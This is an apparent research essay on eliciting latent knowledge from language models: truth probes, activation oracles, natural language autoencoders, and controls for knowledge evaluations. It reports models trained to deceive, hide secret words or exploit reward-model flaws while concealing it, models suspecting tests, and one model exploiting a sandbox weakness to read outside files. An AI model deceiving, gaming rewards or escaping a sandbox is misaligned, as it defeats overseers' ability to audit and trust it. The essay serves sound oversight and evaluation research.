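The two probabilities always add up to 1, so the first term is zero. One of them is always 0, so the second term is zero too. This probe therefore achieves the lowest possible loss even though its output has no connection with truth.

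The proof shows that such probes exist, but not that training would find them or that a linear probe could represent them. Farquhar and colleagues tested this with film reviews that a model had to judge positive or negative, adding "Banana" to a random half of the prompts and "Shed" to the rest. CCS and two other methods that don't use labels then did no better than chance at judging the reviews. Many of the CCS probes, which differed only in their random starting values, instead detected which word had been added with 100% accuracy.

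When the prompts included "Alice thinks it is positive" or "Alice thinks it is negative", the probes predicted Alice's opinion instead of the correct judgement. The researchers acknowledge that these probes may have detected only whether the word in Alice's opinion matched the word at the end of the prompt. A subtler experiment, on sorting texts by topic, avoids this explanation because the prompt did not state Alice's answer to the last question. It showed Alice, who dislikes capitalism, answering correctly about everything except companies. Almost half of the CCS probes predicted the wrong answer Alice would give about a company, although the other methods mostly did not.

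Removing the labels therefore did not stop the experimenter from influencing the result. The probe found whatever feature was most prominent, which depended on the text the experimenter had written. The consistency formula seems to have had little effect, because a standard statistical method that does not use it gave similar answers.

### What the model knows and what a person would believe

Alice's opinion is easy to spot as a distraction because the researchers put it there. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a case where nobody could spot the distraction. An AI system guards a diamond in a vault. It considers complicated plans, predicts what the vault's camera will show after each, and chooses a plan whose predicted footage looks good to people. Some plans look good only because they replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera. If the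 system predicts the footage accurately, it presumably has information about the tampering.

The developers train a *reporter*, which works like a probe on the system's internal state, to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" They can label only the cases they understand. Two different reporters fit these labels. The *direct translator* reads the system's information about the diamond and puts it into words. The *human simulator* works out what a person who saw the video would believe. The two reporters agree on every case people judge correctly, so they have the same training loss. They disagree when tampering fools people, which is when the developers need the answer.

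Mistakes in the labels make this worse. If people wrongly label 100 of 10,000 training cases in a predictable way, the human simulator can match all 10,000 labels, but the direct translator will match only 9,900. Training would then favour the human simulator.

One proposed way to favour the direct translator without better labels, described in the Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, is to reward reporters whose answers depend more on the system's internal state. But a reporter could use that state as a source of random numbers to choose among the possibilities that a person would consider consistent with the video. Its answers would then depend on the internal state without indicating what had happened to the diamond.

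Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, turned the argument into a theorem. If the people or programs that grade a system's answers make no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, any training method that doesn't favor some perfectly performing systems over others may produce one that gives the answers the graders would approve instead of an honest one. If the graders make mistakes in training that a system can learn, every system that performs perfectly in training is dishonest.

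The title overstates the result. The theorem shows that a method that judges a system only by its behaviour cannot be certain the system is honest. It does not show how often training would produce the dishonest system, and a method that also examines the system's internals might have grounds for telling the honest system from the dishonest one.

### Models trained to be wrong for Bob

Experiments can measure how often a probe finds the truth. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, fine-tuned models to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name Alice and to make systematic errors when it contained the name Bob. In one task, the model judged whether additions were correct, and for Bob it accepted only sums whose first digit was one too high, such as 23 + 45 = 78. They fine-tuned eight base models on each of 12 tasks, producing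 96 "quirky" models.

The probes were trained only on Alice's prompts, where the right answer and the answer the model was going to give were nearly always the same. A probe could therefore have fit the labels by learning to read either one. The two differ on Bob's prompts, so testing the probe there shows which it learned.

The probes mostly followed the truth. Mallen and colleagues measured this as the share of a gap:

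gap recovered = (probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor),

where all the values are AUROCs. The ceiling came from a probe trained and tested with correct labels on Alice's prompts, and the floor from one trained with Bob's wrong labels on Bob's. The best method recovered 89% of the gap. In a harder test, the researchers trained it on Alice's easiest questions and tested it on Bob's hardest. It reached an AUROC of 0.79, between a floor of 0.53 and a ceiling of 0.87, and so recovered about 75%.

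Probes on middle layers tended to follow the truth, while some on later layers followed the model's output. An evaluator could therefore cheat by choosing the layer that did best on Bob's prompts. Mallen and colleagues avoided this by choosing a layer based on how well the probes did on the kind of prompt used to train them. They took the earliest layer where the probe's performance above chance was within 5% of the best layer's.

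CCS recovered 54% of the gap in the harder test when it was trained on Alice's easy questions, but 15% when it was trained on all the questions, including Bob's hard ones. This counts against its supposed advantage, which was that it could also learn from questions nobody could label.

The experiment is encouraging because it separates the truth from what the model will output. But it does not settle the problem of the diamond, because it includes no human labeller whose mistakes on hard questions the probe could have learned to predict.

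### New wording, new topics and models that deceive

A probe that reads a model's knowledge should still work when the statements are reworded. In one of Mallen and colleagues' tests on Mistral 7B, the share of the gap recovered by CCS fell from 67% to about zero when the prompts used a mix of at least ten wordings. The best probe trained with labels fell only from 87% to 83%.

When a probe fails on reworded statements, the cause may be the probe or the model. According to *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025), some earlier truth probes failed even on negated versions of their own training statements, perhaps only because they had learned the wrong pattern. To test the model instead, the researchers also trained probes on increasingly unfamiliar wordings. Where these probes did badly too, the researchers concluded that the model's own representation of truth depends on how closely a statement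 superficially resembles familiar text. This is plausible, but a poor score shows only that this kind of probe could not find the information at that layer.

In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) trained probes on Llama 3.3 70B using five kinds of statement: definitions, facts about the world, logical inferences, facts about fictional worlds and ethical judgements. A probe trained on one kind generally worked well on the others. But the probes scored only about 0.55, barely better than guessing, on sycophantic lies, in which the model abandoned its original answer to agree with a user who claimed to be an expert.

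The probes did about as badly when the prompt asked the model to pretend to be dishonest. In this case, the researchers labeled true statements as lies because those statements violated the user's expectations. A probe trained on these reversed labels scored about 0.28 on the ordinary statements, as one would expect if it had partly learned to detect falsehood.

A single probe trained on all the kinds of data did well on all of them. Ying and colleagues take this as evidence that the model has a general representation of truth that the narrower probes missed. But this probe had labelled examples of each kind of lie, which an evaluator looking for an unfamiliar kind would not have. The scores of about 0.55 are therefore the better guide to how well a probe would perform in that case.

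Models that learn to deceive are a harder case. Jayabahu (2026) reports in *The Truth Was Never Gone* that earlier deception probes had reached AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.999, but that other researchers had found scores well below chance after certain kinds of training. A score below chance does not by itself show that the model has hidden the truth or stopped representing it.

Jayabahu shows how the probe's labels could produce the same result. In a simple game, the prompt gives the model a secret value of 0 or 1, which it should report truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. If an evaluator trains a probe only on conversations with allies, the true value and the value the model should report are always the same. With rivals they are always opposite, so for any such probe

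AUROC for the prescribed answer = 1 − AUROC for the truth.

Jayabahu tested the ally-trained probe on a version of Gemma 2 9B that had learned through rewards to deceive every rival. At the final layer, the probe scored 0.006 against the truth and therefore 0.994 against the prescribed lie. A probe trained on conversations with both allies and rivals scored 1.000 on the same activations, so they still contained the true value. Ally-trained probes also scored perfectly at some earlier layers, which fits Mallen and colleagues' finding that later layers are more likely to reflect the output.

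Retraining a probe for each prompt can be just as misleading. With one prompt for Llama 3.1 8B, a retrained probe scored 0.080 on rivals, while one trained on a different prompt scored 0.986. Both scored perfectly on allies, so an evaluator without labelled examples of deception could not have known which to trust.

The experiment's prompt stated the secret value, so the successful probe may have been reading a copy of the prompt. Jayabahu also tried a version in which models had to infer the value, but none deceived reliably.

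### Information the model does not use

Even a probe that passes every control shows only that information is *decodable*, meaning a classifier can extract it from the activations. The model may not use that information. For example, the activations may carry information about the length of a question that has no effect on the model's answer.

To find out whether a model uses some information, researchers change the activations and see what happens to the answers. If w is the probe's direction, scaled to length 1, they can remove it or add more of it:

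removal: h′ = h − (w·h)w

steering: h′ = h + αw,

where α sets the strength. If the model uses what the probe reads, its answers should change in a predictable way.

When Ying and colleagues steered Llama along directions specific to one kind of truth, the model became more confident in correct answers relative to wrong ones. Steering along the general truth direction made it slightly worse. The direction that worked best as an all-purpose detector may therefore play no part in how the model produces true answers.

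Removing a direction can give a false negative, because the model may hold the same information in several places. Ying and colleagues found five orthogonal directions that all distinguished true from false across topics. A model that has lost one of them could still use the other four. The title of *Refit the Probe* (2026) states that removing a single direction "Is Not a Necessity Test" and suggests training a new probe after the removal to see whether the information is still there.

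Steering can give a false positive, because the added activations may supply the answer. In *Steerable but Not Decodable*, steering got most of the models to do the colour task, although no probe could find the relevant information in their activations. Steering that only makes a model more likely to write "yes" will seem to improve the model's knowledge on any test where most of the right answers are "yes", so a fair test needs as many questions whose answer is "no". It also needs a comparison with random directions of the same strength, because any large enough disturbance can change what a model writes. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) uses this kind of control, along with random labels.

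## Language models that describe another model's activations

An evaluator has to train a separate probe for each question, and each probe outputs only a score. A *verbalizer* is a language model that describes another model's activations in words, so an evaluator can ask it almost anything. But a verbalizer can also use its own knowledge to write a plausible description that barely depends on the activations.

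### How a verbalizer gets its answer

Suppose a target model processes the sentence "My name is Maria Silva". An evaluator records the activations and inserts them into a verbalizer where it would normally process words. The evaluator then asks what this person's favourite food is, and the verbalizer writes "pizza".

The target may have learned in training that Silva likes pizza, and the verbalizer may have read this from the activations. But activations also carry much of the text the target was processing, so the verbalizer may have reconstructed that text and answered from it, which researchers call *text inversion*. If the text mentioned pizza, it supplied the answer. If it gave only a name, the verbalizer could have guessed or used something it learned about Silva in its own training.

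Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026) tested two methods in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* Patchscopes needs no training when the verbalizer is a copy of the target. It inserts the activation from one word into each layer of the verbalizer in turn, and the test usually counts Patchscopes as correct if any of the resulting outputs contains the answer. Latent interpretation tuning (LIT) first trains the verbalizer on questions and answers about activations. It then inserts the activations from every word at one layer and produces a single answer.

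### The same score without activations

The first experiment used an existing test of six kinds of fact, such as a country's currency or an athlete's sport. As a baseline, Li and colleagues gave the model the original text and the question, but no activations. The table shows the average percentage of correct answers.

| Model | LIT | Patchscopes | Text only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 64 | 38 | 64 |
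| Ministral 8B | 61 | 27 | 68 |

The baseline shows that a verbalizer could pass this test without reading any of the target's knowledge. These scores do not prove that LIT ignored that knowledge, however. The target and the verbalizer were versions of the same model and had learned the same facts, so a method that read the target's knowledge perfectly would have scored about as well as the baseline.

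Verbalizers could answer by text inversion only if the activations contained enough of the input. To check this, Li and colleagues trained another model on 8.8 million passages to reconstruct a text from its activations. They gave the often imperfect reconstructions to an ordinary Llama along with the questions. With activations from every word, this two-step method also averaged 64%. With one activation, it averaged about 30%, while Patchscopes averaged about 10% with the same activation and only one try. Verbalizers could therefore have answered from reconstructed text, though the experiment does not show that they did.

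### People who do not exist

To separate the target's knowledge from the verbalizer's, Li and colleagues trained only the target on biographies of, and interviews with, people they had invented. They made three versions of the data. The table shows how often each method correctly named a person's country, using Llama.

| What the target learned | LIT | Text only |
|---|---|---|
| Attributes that fit the person's name | 72% | 36% |
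| The same attributes, shuffled among people | 3% | 2% |
| Invented names and invented attributes | 0% | 0% |

The 72% is weaker evidence that LIT was reading the target than it looks. A name can suggest a country, and the text-only baseline got 36% with no information about these people. The baseline scored lower partly because it tended to give long answers and the test covered only the first 20 tokens.

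Shuffling breaks the connection between names and countries without reducing the target's knowledge. A verbalizer that read that knowledge should still have scored close to 72%, but LIT scored 3%. The verbalizer's answers also matched the original attributes better than they matched the shuffled ones the target had learned, so it was mostly inferring attributes from the names.

The invented attributes guard against lucky guesses. On the shuffled data, Patchscopes got 27% of the favourite board games right, probably because there are few well-known board games and it had many tries, but it got none of the invented games right. However, the invented version requires the verbalizer to write a name it has never encountered, so a score of zero could mean that it extracted some information from the activations but could not produce the name. The shuffled version does not have this problem and is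 the better evidence.

Li and colleagues then trained the verbalizer on invented people too. LIT averaged 24% across the six attributes when both models had learned the facts, and 27% when only the verbalizer had learned them and the activations came from an ordinary Llama. Guessing may account for part of both scores, since the expanded data had at most ten possible answers for each attribute. But the target's knowledge made no visible difference, so the verbalizer supplied the answers, much as helpers in facilitated communication typed the names of pictures that only they had seen.

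The study tested only models with about 8 billion parameters, mostly on short factual questions, and its trained verbalizers had learned from a single, narrow dataset. The activations may also have contained little usable information. A linear probe trained on the activations for the invented people averaged only 25%, so a better verbalizer might not have done much better. This could explain the low scores when the target model knew the facts, but not the 27% score when it didn't.

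### Activation oracles and secret words

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained verbalizers on far more varied data, about a million examples in all. Some examples asked about the instructions a model had received, some asked yes-or-no questions about a text, and some asked for the words that came before or after the activations. The prompt contains placeholders, and at each one the method changes the oracle's own activation h to

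h′ = h + ‖h‖ × v/‖v‖,

where v is the target's activation and ‖h‖ is the length of h. This rescales v to the same length as h, whichever layer it came from.

One of the tests used *secret-word models*, 20 versions of Gemma 2 9B that other researchers had trained to help a user guess a word such as "moon" without writing it. The word was not in the prompt, so text inversion could not supply it. The oracle was trained only on the original Gemma, so it could not have learned each version's word during training. It named the right word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method of reading a model's internals. This meets the main objection of Li and colleagues, because without access to the secret word, the oracle would have had to guess it from the whole vocabulary.

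The secret can still leak through the target's own text. If the target has just written that the thing shines at night, a verbalizer could guess the secret from that clue, as a human player would. Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, therefore also recorded activations while their models answered unrelated requests. Another way to control for this leak is to keep the text the same and change the model. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) did this with models hiding "moon", "ship" or "snow", and gives an example where the descriptions differ even though the text is the same.

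Researchers can also subtract the original model's activations from the fine-tuned model's activations on the same prompt. This removes much of what the text contributes and leaves what fine-tuning changed. Karvonen and colleagues' oracle could use these differences to identify what a model had been trained on, such as risky financial advice. Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, also used activation differences to recover the secret word from most of their models.

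Karvonen and colleagues also repeated the invented-people test, with shuffled attributes and prompts that contained only a name. Their oracles got about 14% right on the open models, compared with about 5% for untrained verbalizers. On Claude Haiku 3.5 the figure was 35%, but the extra training data made no clear difference there. The researchers take the improvement as a sign that the oracles extracted some of the target's knowledge. That is probably true, but a trained oracle may also be better at guessing common foods and sports, so the 5% is not quite the right baseline. Testing the same oracle on an untrained copy of the target would show how much guessing contributes.

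### Questions that the text cannot answer

By June 2026, some oracle developers were treating text inversion as a central problem. In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) point out that much of the standard training data consists of questions about a prompt's wording, which reward an oracle for reconstructing text. They replaced these with questions about what a model would do next. Another language model split a piece of the target's written reasoning in two and wrote a question about the second part. The question had to be hard to answer from the text of the first part but plausibly answerable from the target's activations on that part.

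This change raised the oracle's score on their benchmark from 0.244 to 0.310, on a scale adjusted for chance, and further changes raised it to 0.435. The claim that a question resists text inversion still rests on the judgement of the model that wrote it. The researchers also made a more convincing comparison, with a text-only reader. They asked why a model was about to abandon a line of reasoning. With activations from the last 50 tokens, the original oracle scored 2.10 out of 5, higher than the target model scored when given the same question and the full text. With only the last activation, the oracle scored 1.26.

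*Faithful Activation Verbalization* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) takes nearly the opposite approach, using text inversion as its method. One model reconstructs the text from an activation, and a separate model answers questions using only the reconstruction. If the answer gives the wrong host for an awards ceremony, an evaluator can check whether the reconstruction contains the same mistake. Rewards for preserving general meaning, details and names raised the average score on Llama 3.1 8B from 46% to 61%, compared with 49% for the best earlier method.

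The questions were all about the source text, so the 61% measures how much of the text a reader can recover from one activation, not what the target knows beyond the text. The second model could also draw on its own knowledge to fill in the date of a ceremony that the reconstruction only names, but an evaluator can read the reconstruction to check whether it included the date.

### Oracles that are wrong or silent

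Karvonen and colleagues did not train their oracles to express uncertainty, so the oracles often answer even when they have little information. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech, 2026) compared five ways of estimating whether an answer is right. The four oracles it tested on secret-word models were right between 17% and 65% of the time.

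An oracle's stated confidence gave no useful information. In one example, an oracle reported 100% confidence both when it correctly named "blue" and when it gave a wrong word. Asking 20 times and counting how often each answer came back worked much better. The right answer came back 75% of the time and the wrong one 10%. Bauer and colleagues also used repeated sampling, keeping an answer only when at least eight of ten samples agreed on it. This discarded about four fifths of the cases, but 94% of the remaining answers were right, compared with 47% before filtering.

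The most accurate method gave the oracle a list of all 20 possible words and scored each one. On some oracles this more than doubled the number of correct answers. But the oracle then has to recognize the word rather than recall it, and an auditor who does not know what a model is hiding rarely has such a list. The method also returns a word from the list even when the model has no secret, so an auditor should run it on the original model too.

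Every sample can draw on the same association between a name and a country, so agreement between samples does not show that the answer came from the target.

Oracles can also miss information that is present in the activations. Bersia and Gaintseva thought that training an oracle on the activations of a model with a secret word might make it better at finding that word. They used versions of Qwen3-8B that hinted at secret words such as "leaf". An oracle trained on the original Qwen named the secret word 94% of the time, compared with 71% for oracles trained on models with other secret words and 35% for oracles trained on a model with the same secret word.

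Probes could still find the secret word in the activations of the oracle that failed to write it. One possible reason for the failure is that the secret was present throughout the oracle's training, so it never helped distinguish between answers, and the oracle learned to ignore it. Whatever the cause, a verbalizer's failure to report hidden knowledge is weak evidence that a model has none, especially if the verbalizer was trained on that model.

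### Descriptions without a question

A question to an oracle can suggest its own answer. For example, asking whether a model thinks its user is Russian gives the oracle a plausible thing to say. *Natural language autoencoders* (NLAs) avoid this by describing an activation without being asked a specific question. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026), Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues at Anthropic built NLAs from two copies of the target model. One copy, the *verbalizer*, reads an activation and writes a short description of it. The other, the *reconstructor*, tries to reproduce the activation from the description alone.

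Training rewards the verbalizer when the reconstruction is close to the original. The usual measure is the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − (average squared error of the reconstruction) / (average squared error of always predicting the mean).

If always predicting the average activation gives an error of 10 and the reconstruction gives an error of 3, the FVE is 0.7. A perfect reconstruction has an FVE of 1.

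Nobody has to label the activations, but the descriptions do not come entirely from the target. The verbalizer wrote nonsense at first, so the researchers gave texts to Claude Opus 4.5, asked it what a language model reading them would be thinking about, and trained both copies on its guesses. Training on the guesses alone produced an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4, and training on reconstruction then raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8.

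The best evidence for NLAs comes from cases where researchers could check a description independently. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian to a message in English. The descriptions mentioned Russian long before the reply, and before vodka came up in the message, while references to other foreign languages stayed near zero. The researchers suspected that some training examples paired a translated question with an untranslated answer, and they found such examples when they searched the training data. Those examples existed regardless of what the verbalizer wrote, so it could hardly have supplied the finding itself.

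NLAs also seem to detect when a model suspects a test but does not mention it. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that the descriptions indicated such suspicions on 26% of problems in SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, and in less than 1% of real conversations. But a verbalizer that recognised a typical test question from the text could produce the same difference. The rate tended to fall when Fraser-Taliente and colleagues rewrote the tests to be more realistic, but the rewriting also made the text look less like a test. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld (2026) make the related objection that an internal state that merely registers artificial wording would respond to such changes in the same way as a belief about being tested.

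In another experiment, an AI agent investigated a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that other researchers had trained to exploit known flaws in the system that scores its answers, and to hide that it does so. The agent found the underlying motive in 12–15% of its attempts when it had an NLA but no access to the training data, and in less than 3% when it had other tools.

The verbalizer in this experiment started as a copy of the model under investigation, as the researchers acknowledge, so it had learned about the same flaws. When it described an odd recipe as exploiting a known flaw, it may have been using its own knowledge. This hardly matters to an auditor who wants to find out what the model has learned, because the verbalizer got that knowledge from the model. But the description is much weaker evidence that the model was thinking about the flaw while writing the recipe. Li and colleagues'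 experiments show how easily a verbalizer can add its own knowledge to a description.

### Good reconstruction and false descriptions

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that the descriptions contain false details. For a poem about a rabbit, one description quoted a line about a white jacket that was not in the text. Statements were right more often when they concerned the general theme rather than specifics, or when they recurred at several words in a row. The researchers therefore read the descriptions mainly for themes. Readers can easily catch a made-up quotation by checking the text, but they can't check a description of the model's reasoning this way.

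Better reconstruction did not reduce the rate of false claims, which stayed about the same throughout training. In principle it need not, as Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, proves. Suppose the verbalizer exchanged the words "rabbit" and "mouse" in everything it wrote, and the reconstructor changed them back before reading. If V is the verbalizer, R the reconstructor and s the exchange, then

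R(s⁻¹(s(V(h)))) = R(V(h)).

The reconstruction is identical, so the FVE is too, but a person reading the description would think of the wrong animal. A high FVE therefore shows that the description contains enough information to identify the activation, but not that its words have their ordinary meaning.

The proof does not show whether such codes develop in practice. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found little sign of them, since paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French lowered the FVE only slightly. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) did find them in all five runs of standard training, on small artificial tasks where every fact was known. The original reconstructor depended on certain false statements. A second reconstructor, trained separately, mostly did not, but it still depended on the true ones, so swapping the reconstructor is a useful way to expose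 a private code.

Training can also preserve false descriptions that are not in code. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* reports on an NLA for Qwen2.5-7B that was deliberately started with implausible guesses about what the model was thinking. Although 99.3% of its claims were implausible, it reached an FVE of 0.68, compared with 0.70 for an NLA that started with sensible guesses. Even with the sensible start, the share of plausible claims fell from 21% to 7.6% during training. Anthropic's much larger NLA did better, but these results show that a high reconstruction score is weak evidence that the descriptions are true. The implausible descriptions may have scored well partly because they usually quoted the last word of the text correctly, which helps the reconstructor a good deal.

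Critics disagree about how much the false details contribute. Dingeto changed one specific claim at a time in the descriptions from a Qwen2.5-7B NLA and found that only about 2% of the changes detectably affected the reconstruction. That is a lower bound, because the test was not very sensitive. *Anthropic's NLA(Natural Language Autoencoder) is mostly confabulated... until I fixed the reward* reports a test on a larger Qwen model, where about 90% of the specific claims had no support in the text. Replacing all the names, numbers and quotations at once lowered the FVE by 0.219, while replacing the general themes lowered it by 0.072. The two results are compatible if each detail carries little information but the details together carry a lot. A wrong name can still be informative, since "James" in place of "Mike" indicates that the text mentions a man.

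The same post describes adding a reward for names and numbers that appear in the text. The accuracy of these details rose from 12% to 42%, and the FVE hardly changed. The descriptions become less misleading, but the added reward is for repeating the input, which an evaluator already has, rather than for making true statements about the model's reasoning.

Denamganaï directly measured how well a reader can use the descriptions to tell true from false. For each conversation, a language model wrote a true account and several rivals that changed one or two details. Another model, the reader, had to pick the true account using either the NLA's description or the transcript. Since the wording alone might reveal the true account, Denamganaï applied the usual correction for guessing, but used the score readers got with a different conversation's description or transcript as the guessing rate. The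 corrected score was 12% with descriptions of Qwen2.5-7B's activations and about 25% with descriptions of Gemma 3 12B's, compared with 92–100% with the transcript. Readers did much better when they only had to identify which conversation a description belonged to.

An evaluator can learn facts about a conversation by reading the transcript. An NLA would be more useful for questions the transcript can't answer, such as whether a hint in the prompt caused the model's answer. Denamganaï determined this by running the model again without the hint. A linear probe could detect the hint's influence in the activations, but the NLA's descriptions never mentioned the hint, and readers could learn little from them about its influence.

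Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, ran a similar test on Qwen3-8B and found that results stopped improving after the first 100 steps of training. On two other tests, identifying when a book was written and how the model was solving a mathematics problem, the descriptions became less useful after that point even though the reconstructions kept improving.

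Their most encouraging result is about latent knowledge. They asked Qwen3-8B to judge a blog writer's age group, the period of a book or the native language of an essay's author. Across 32 ways of asking, Qwen nearly always did better reading an NLA's descriptions of Qwen's own activations than reading the text itself. The descriptions cannot have helped just by reconstructing the text, because Qwen did worse when it had the whole text.

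The verbalizer might still have supplied part of the answer. It was a copy of Qwen with extra training in describing texts, and that training may have taught it to notice when a text was written. An evaluator could test this by training another copy of Qwen on the same descriptions, but giving it the texts instead of the activations. If that copy identified the period just as well, the improvement would have come from the training rather than from information in the activations that was missing from the text.

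## An evaluation design that separates the two sources

Each control described so far blocks one way the elicitation procedure can supply an answer. A real evaluation usually gives the model several kinds of help, so it needs several controls, and some of them work only if the evaluator applies them early.

Suppose a developer wants to know whether its model has learned how a certain make of industrial controller works. Waterworks use the controller to run their pumps, so a model that has learned this might be more dangerous. The controller's service manuals were in the training data, and an evaluator has written several hundred questions from them.

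Before asking any questions, the evaluator writes down the claim ("the model knows what is in these manuals"), the kinds of help the model will get, the number of attempts and the scoring rule. This preregistration prevents evaluators from choosing the most convenient analysis once they have the results. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) points out that behavioural experiments on AI often have nothing like a held-out test set to protect them. *PREP-Eval*, by Carro, Burnell and colleagues, makes preregistration part of a general protocol for AI evaluations. Preregistration takes some planning time, and the evaluator has to report any change to the plan that a bug makes necessary.

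### The steps in order

The evaluator first asks the target model each question in open form, without answer options or leading questions that could supply information, and records its answers. The order matters mainly because people can't forget an answer they have read and may hint at it later, whereas the evaluator can always start again with a fresh copy of the model. Much of what the model knows won't show up at this stage.

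The evaluator then gives help in fixed stages. The model might get ten attempts instead of one, then four answer options, then solved questions about other controllers, then fine-tuning on such questions. Every question gets the same help, whether or not the model has already answered it correctly. The stages show where a gain came from, but any one of them can still supply answers. Each stage also requires testing every model in the comparison again.

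METR's example guidelines for testing AI agents (2024) include a useful rule about which facts an evaluator may supply. If a model fails because it lacks a fact that would help on every task, such as the current date or how its tools work, the evaluator can put that fact in every prompt. If the missing fact matters only for one task, the failure counts.

The elicitor, the person or model that writes the prompts and follow-up questions, should not know the answers. Otherwise it may supply them unintentionally, as the helpers did in facilitated communication. An engineer who has serviced these controllers, or a language model trained on the same manuals, may know the answers without seeing the answer key. The evaluator can check by having the elicitor take the test alone. A control model is a good choice of elicitor because it lacks the knowledge being tested. Ideally, the elicitor also doesn't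 know which model is the target, because people may try harder with a model they expect to succeed. The drawback is that an elicitor who doesn't know the subject will miss some useful follow-up questions. An engineer, for example, might notice that a reply is one step away from the right answer and ask about that step.

Next, a control model goes through the same procedure. Its score includes any gains from lucky guesses, patterns in the wrong options, inferences from hints, and anything the examples or fine-tuning taught. The wording of the prompts may need to differ between models, though. If the elicitor spends a week improving a prompt for the target, the control may do badly with it only because it suits a different model. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government bodies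 from nine countries and the European Union, makes a similar point: scoring should always be the same for every model, but a prompt that works badly on a model is little evidence of what it could do. Each model should therefore get the same time and budget for developing its own prompts. This roughly doubles the work, even if a control model is available.

The false-target run repeats every step that used the answer key, with plausible wrong answers in place of the right ones. Fewer steps use the key when the elicitor is blind to it, but someone may still have written hints from it, or a program may have used it to pick the best prompt. Whoever handles the false key should not know that it is false. If the hints lead the model to wrong answers about as often as to right ones, the hints are supplying the answers. The run requires another round of elicitation, unless only the grading used the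 key. In that case, the evaluator just has to grade the existing answers again.

Finally, graders score the answers to held-out questions in shuffled order, without knowing which model or stage produced each one. Holding out questions prevents the evaluator from fitting the procedure to the test, and blind grading prevents graders from being more generous to the target. However, holding out questions makes the final test smaller. The International Network suggests, as a starting point, using 70–80% of the items for tuning and 20–30% for the final test. With 200 questions, that leaves 40 to 60 for the final test, so the result is roughly half as precise as it would be with all 200.

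The answer key should also be stored where the model can't reach it. In its system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reports that an outside tester saw the model exploit a weakness in its sandbox, a closed test environment, to read files outside the sandbox. Anthropic rated the incident low severity, but in a knowledge test, a file outside the sandbox could be the answer key.

### Finding a model that lacks the knowledge

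An imperfect control can bias the result in either direction. If the control is worse than the target at using cues, it scores too low, and the target seems to know more than it does. The control may also have some of the knowledge being tested, in which case it scores too high and the target seems to know less than it does.

An earlier checkpoint (a copy of the model saved partway through training) can have both faults, because it is less capable than the finished model and may already have been trained on some of the manuals. The developer can easily use one, but outside evaluators need the developer to share it.

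If the controller came out recently, the control can be a model whose training data ended before then. Li and colleagues suggest training cutoffs as a natural way to find knowledge that only one of two models has. A commenter on the LessWrong post *can frontier models autocomplete safety research* proposes using them to test whether a model has memorised a research paper. An older model's guesses, based only on the title and authors, indicate how much of the paper a model could make up without having read it. Older models are usually weaker, so this control tends to overstate what the target knows. It also works better for dated facts than for skills, which rarely have a date.

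Invented facts allow a much closer match. The evaluator writes a manual for a controller that doesn't exist and trains a copy of the target on it. The original model is the control. This tests whether the procedure can find such knowledge and how much the procedure itself supplies, but it can't show whether the target knows the real manuals. Models may store newly taught facts differently, since Deeb and Roger found them easier to remove than facts from the original training.

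The control that best fits the counterfactual test is a second model, trained in the same way but without the manuals. Training this control would be extremely expensive for a leading model. Removing the right amount of data is also hard. Forum posts may repeat information from the manuals, so removing only the manuals could leave some of the knowledge in the control. Removing everything about industrial controllers would make the control worse at using hints.

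Unlearning the manuals takes fewer resources than training a control without them, but it is a poor substitute because the elicitation procedure may bring the knowledge back. The control's score then rises with the target's, and the small difference between them makes the target seem to know almost nothing.

An evaluator can check how well the control matches the target by asking both models questions about an invented controller that neither has encountered, with the same kinds of options and hints. If the target gets 45% of these right and the control 40%, the target is better at using cues, and the control's score on the real questions is probably a few points too low. The evaluator can also use two controls with opposite faults, such as an older model and an unlearned copy. The right figure is then likely to be between the two estimates.

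### Two hundred questions

Suppose the evaluator has 200 held-out questions with four options each. After elicitation, the target gets 62% of them right. The usual correction for guessing, at 25%, gives an estimate that it knows 49% of the answers. The control model, after the same procedure, gets 41% right. Using that figure as the guessing rate gives

(0.62 − 0.41) / (1 − 0.41) = 0.36.

The target knew roughly 71 answers and got 53 of the remaining 129 right in the same ways the control did. Correcting for random guessing would have given an estimate of known answers about 27 higher.

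Both scores are uncertain, because another 200 questions would have given slightly different results. If p is the target's score and g the control's, and the two are independent, the standard error of the estimate is

√{ [SE(p) / (1 − g)]² + [(1 − p) × SE(g) / (1 − g)²]² }.

Each score has a standard error of about 3.5 points. The target's score contributes 5.8 points of error to the estimate of the target's knowledge and the control's score contributes 3.8, which combine to a standard error of about 7 points. The 95% range for the target's knowledge is therefore roughly 22% to 49%.

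The two scores are probably correlated, because both models answered the same questions and some questions are easier for both. That would make the standard error smaller than 7 points. If the models' results have a correlation of 0.3 across questions, it is about 6. But it could be larger than 7 if the questions come in groups, such as five about each page of a manual, because a model may know all five answers or none.

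The estimate also depends on assumptions. If one of them is false, adding more questions would not correct the resulting error. The table shows what the estimate should have been in that case.

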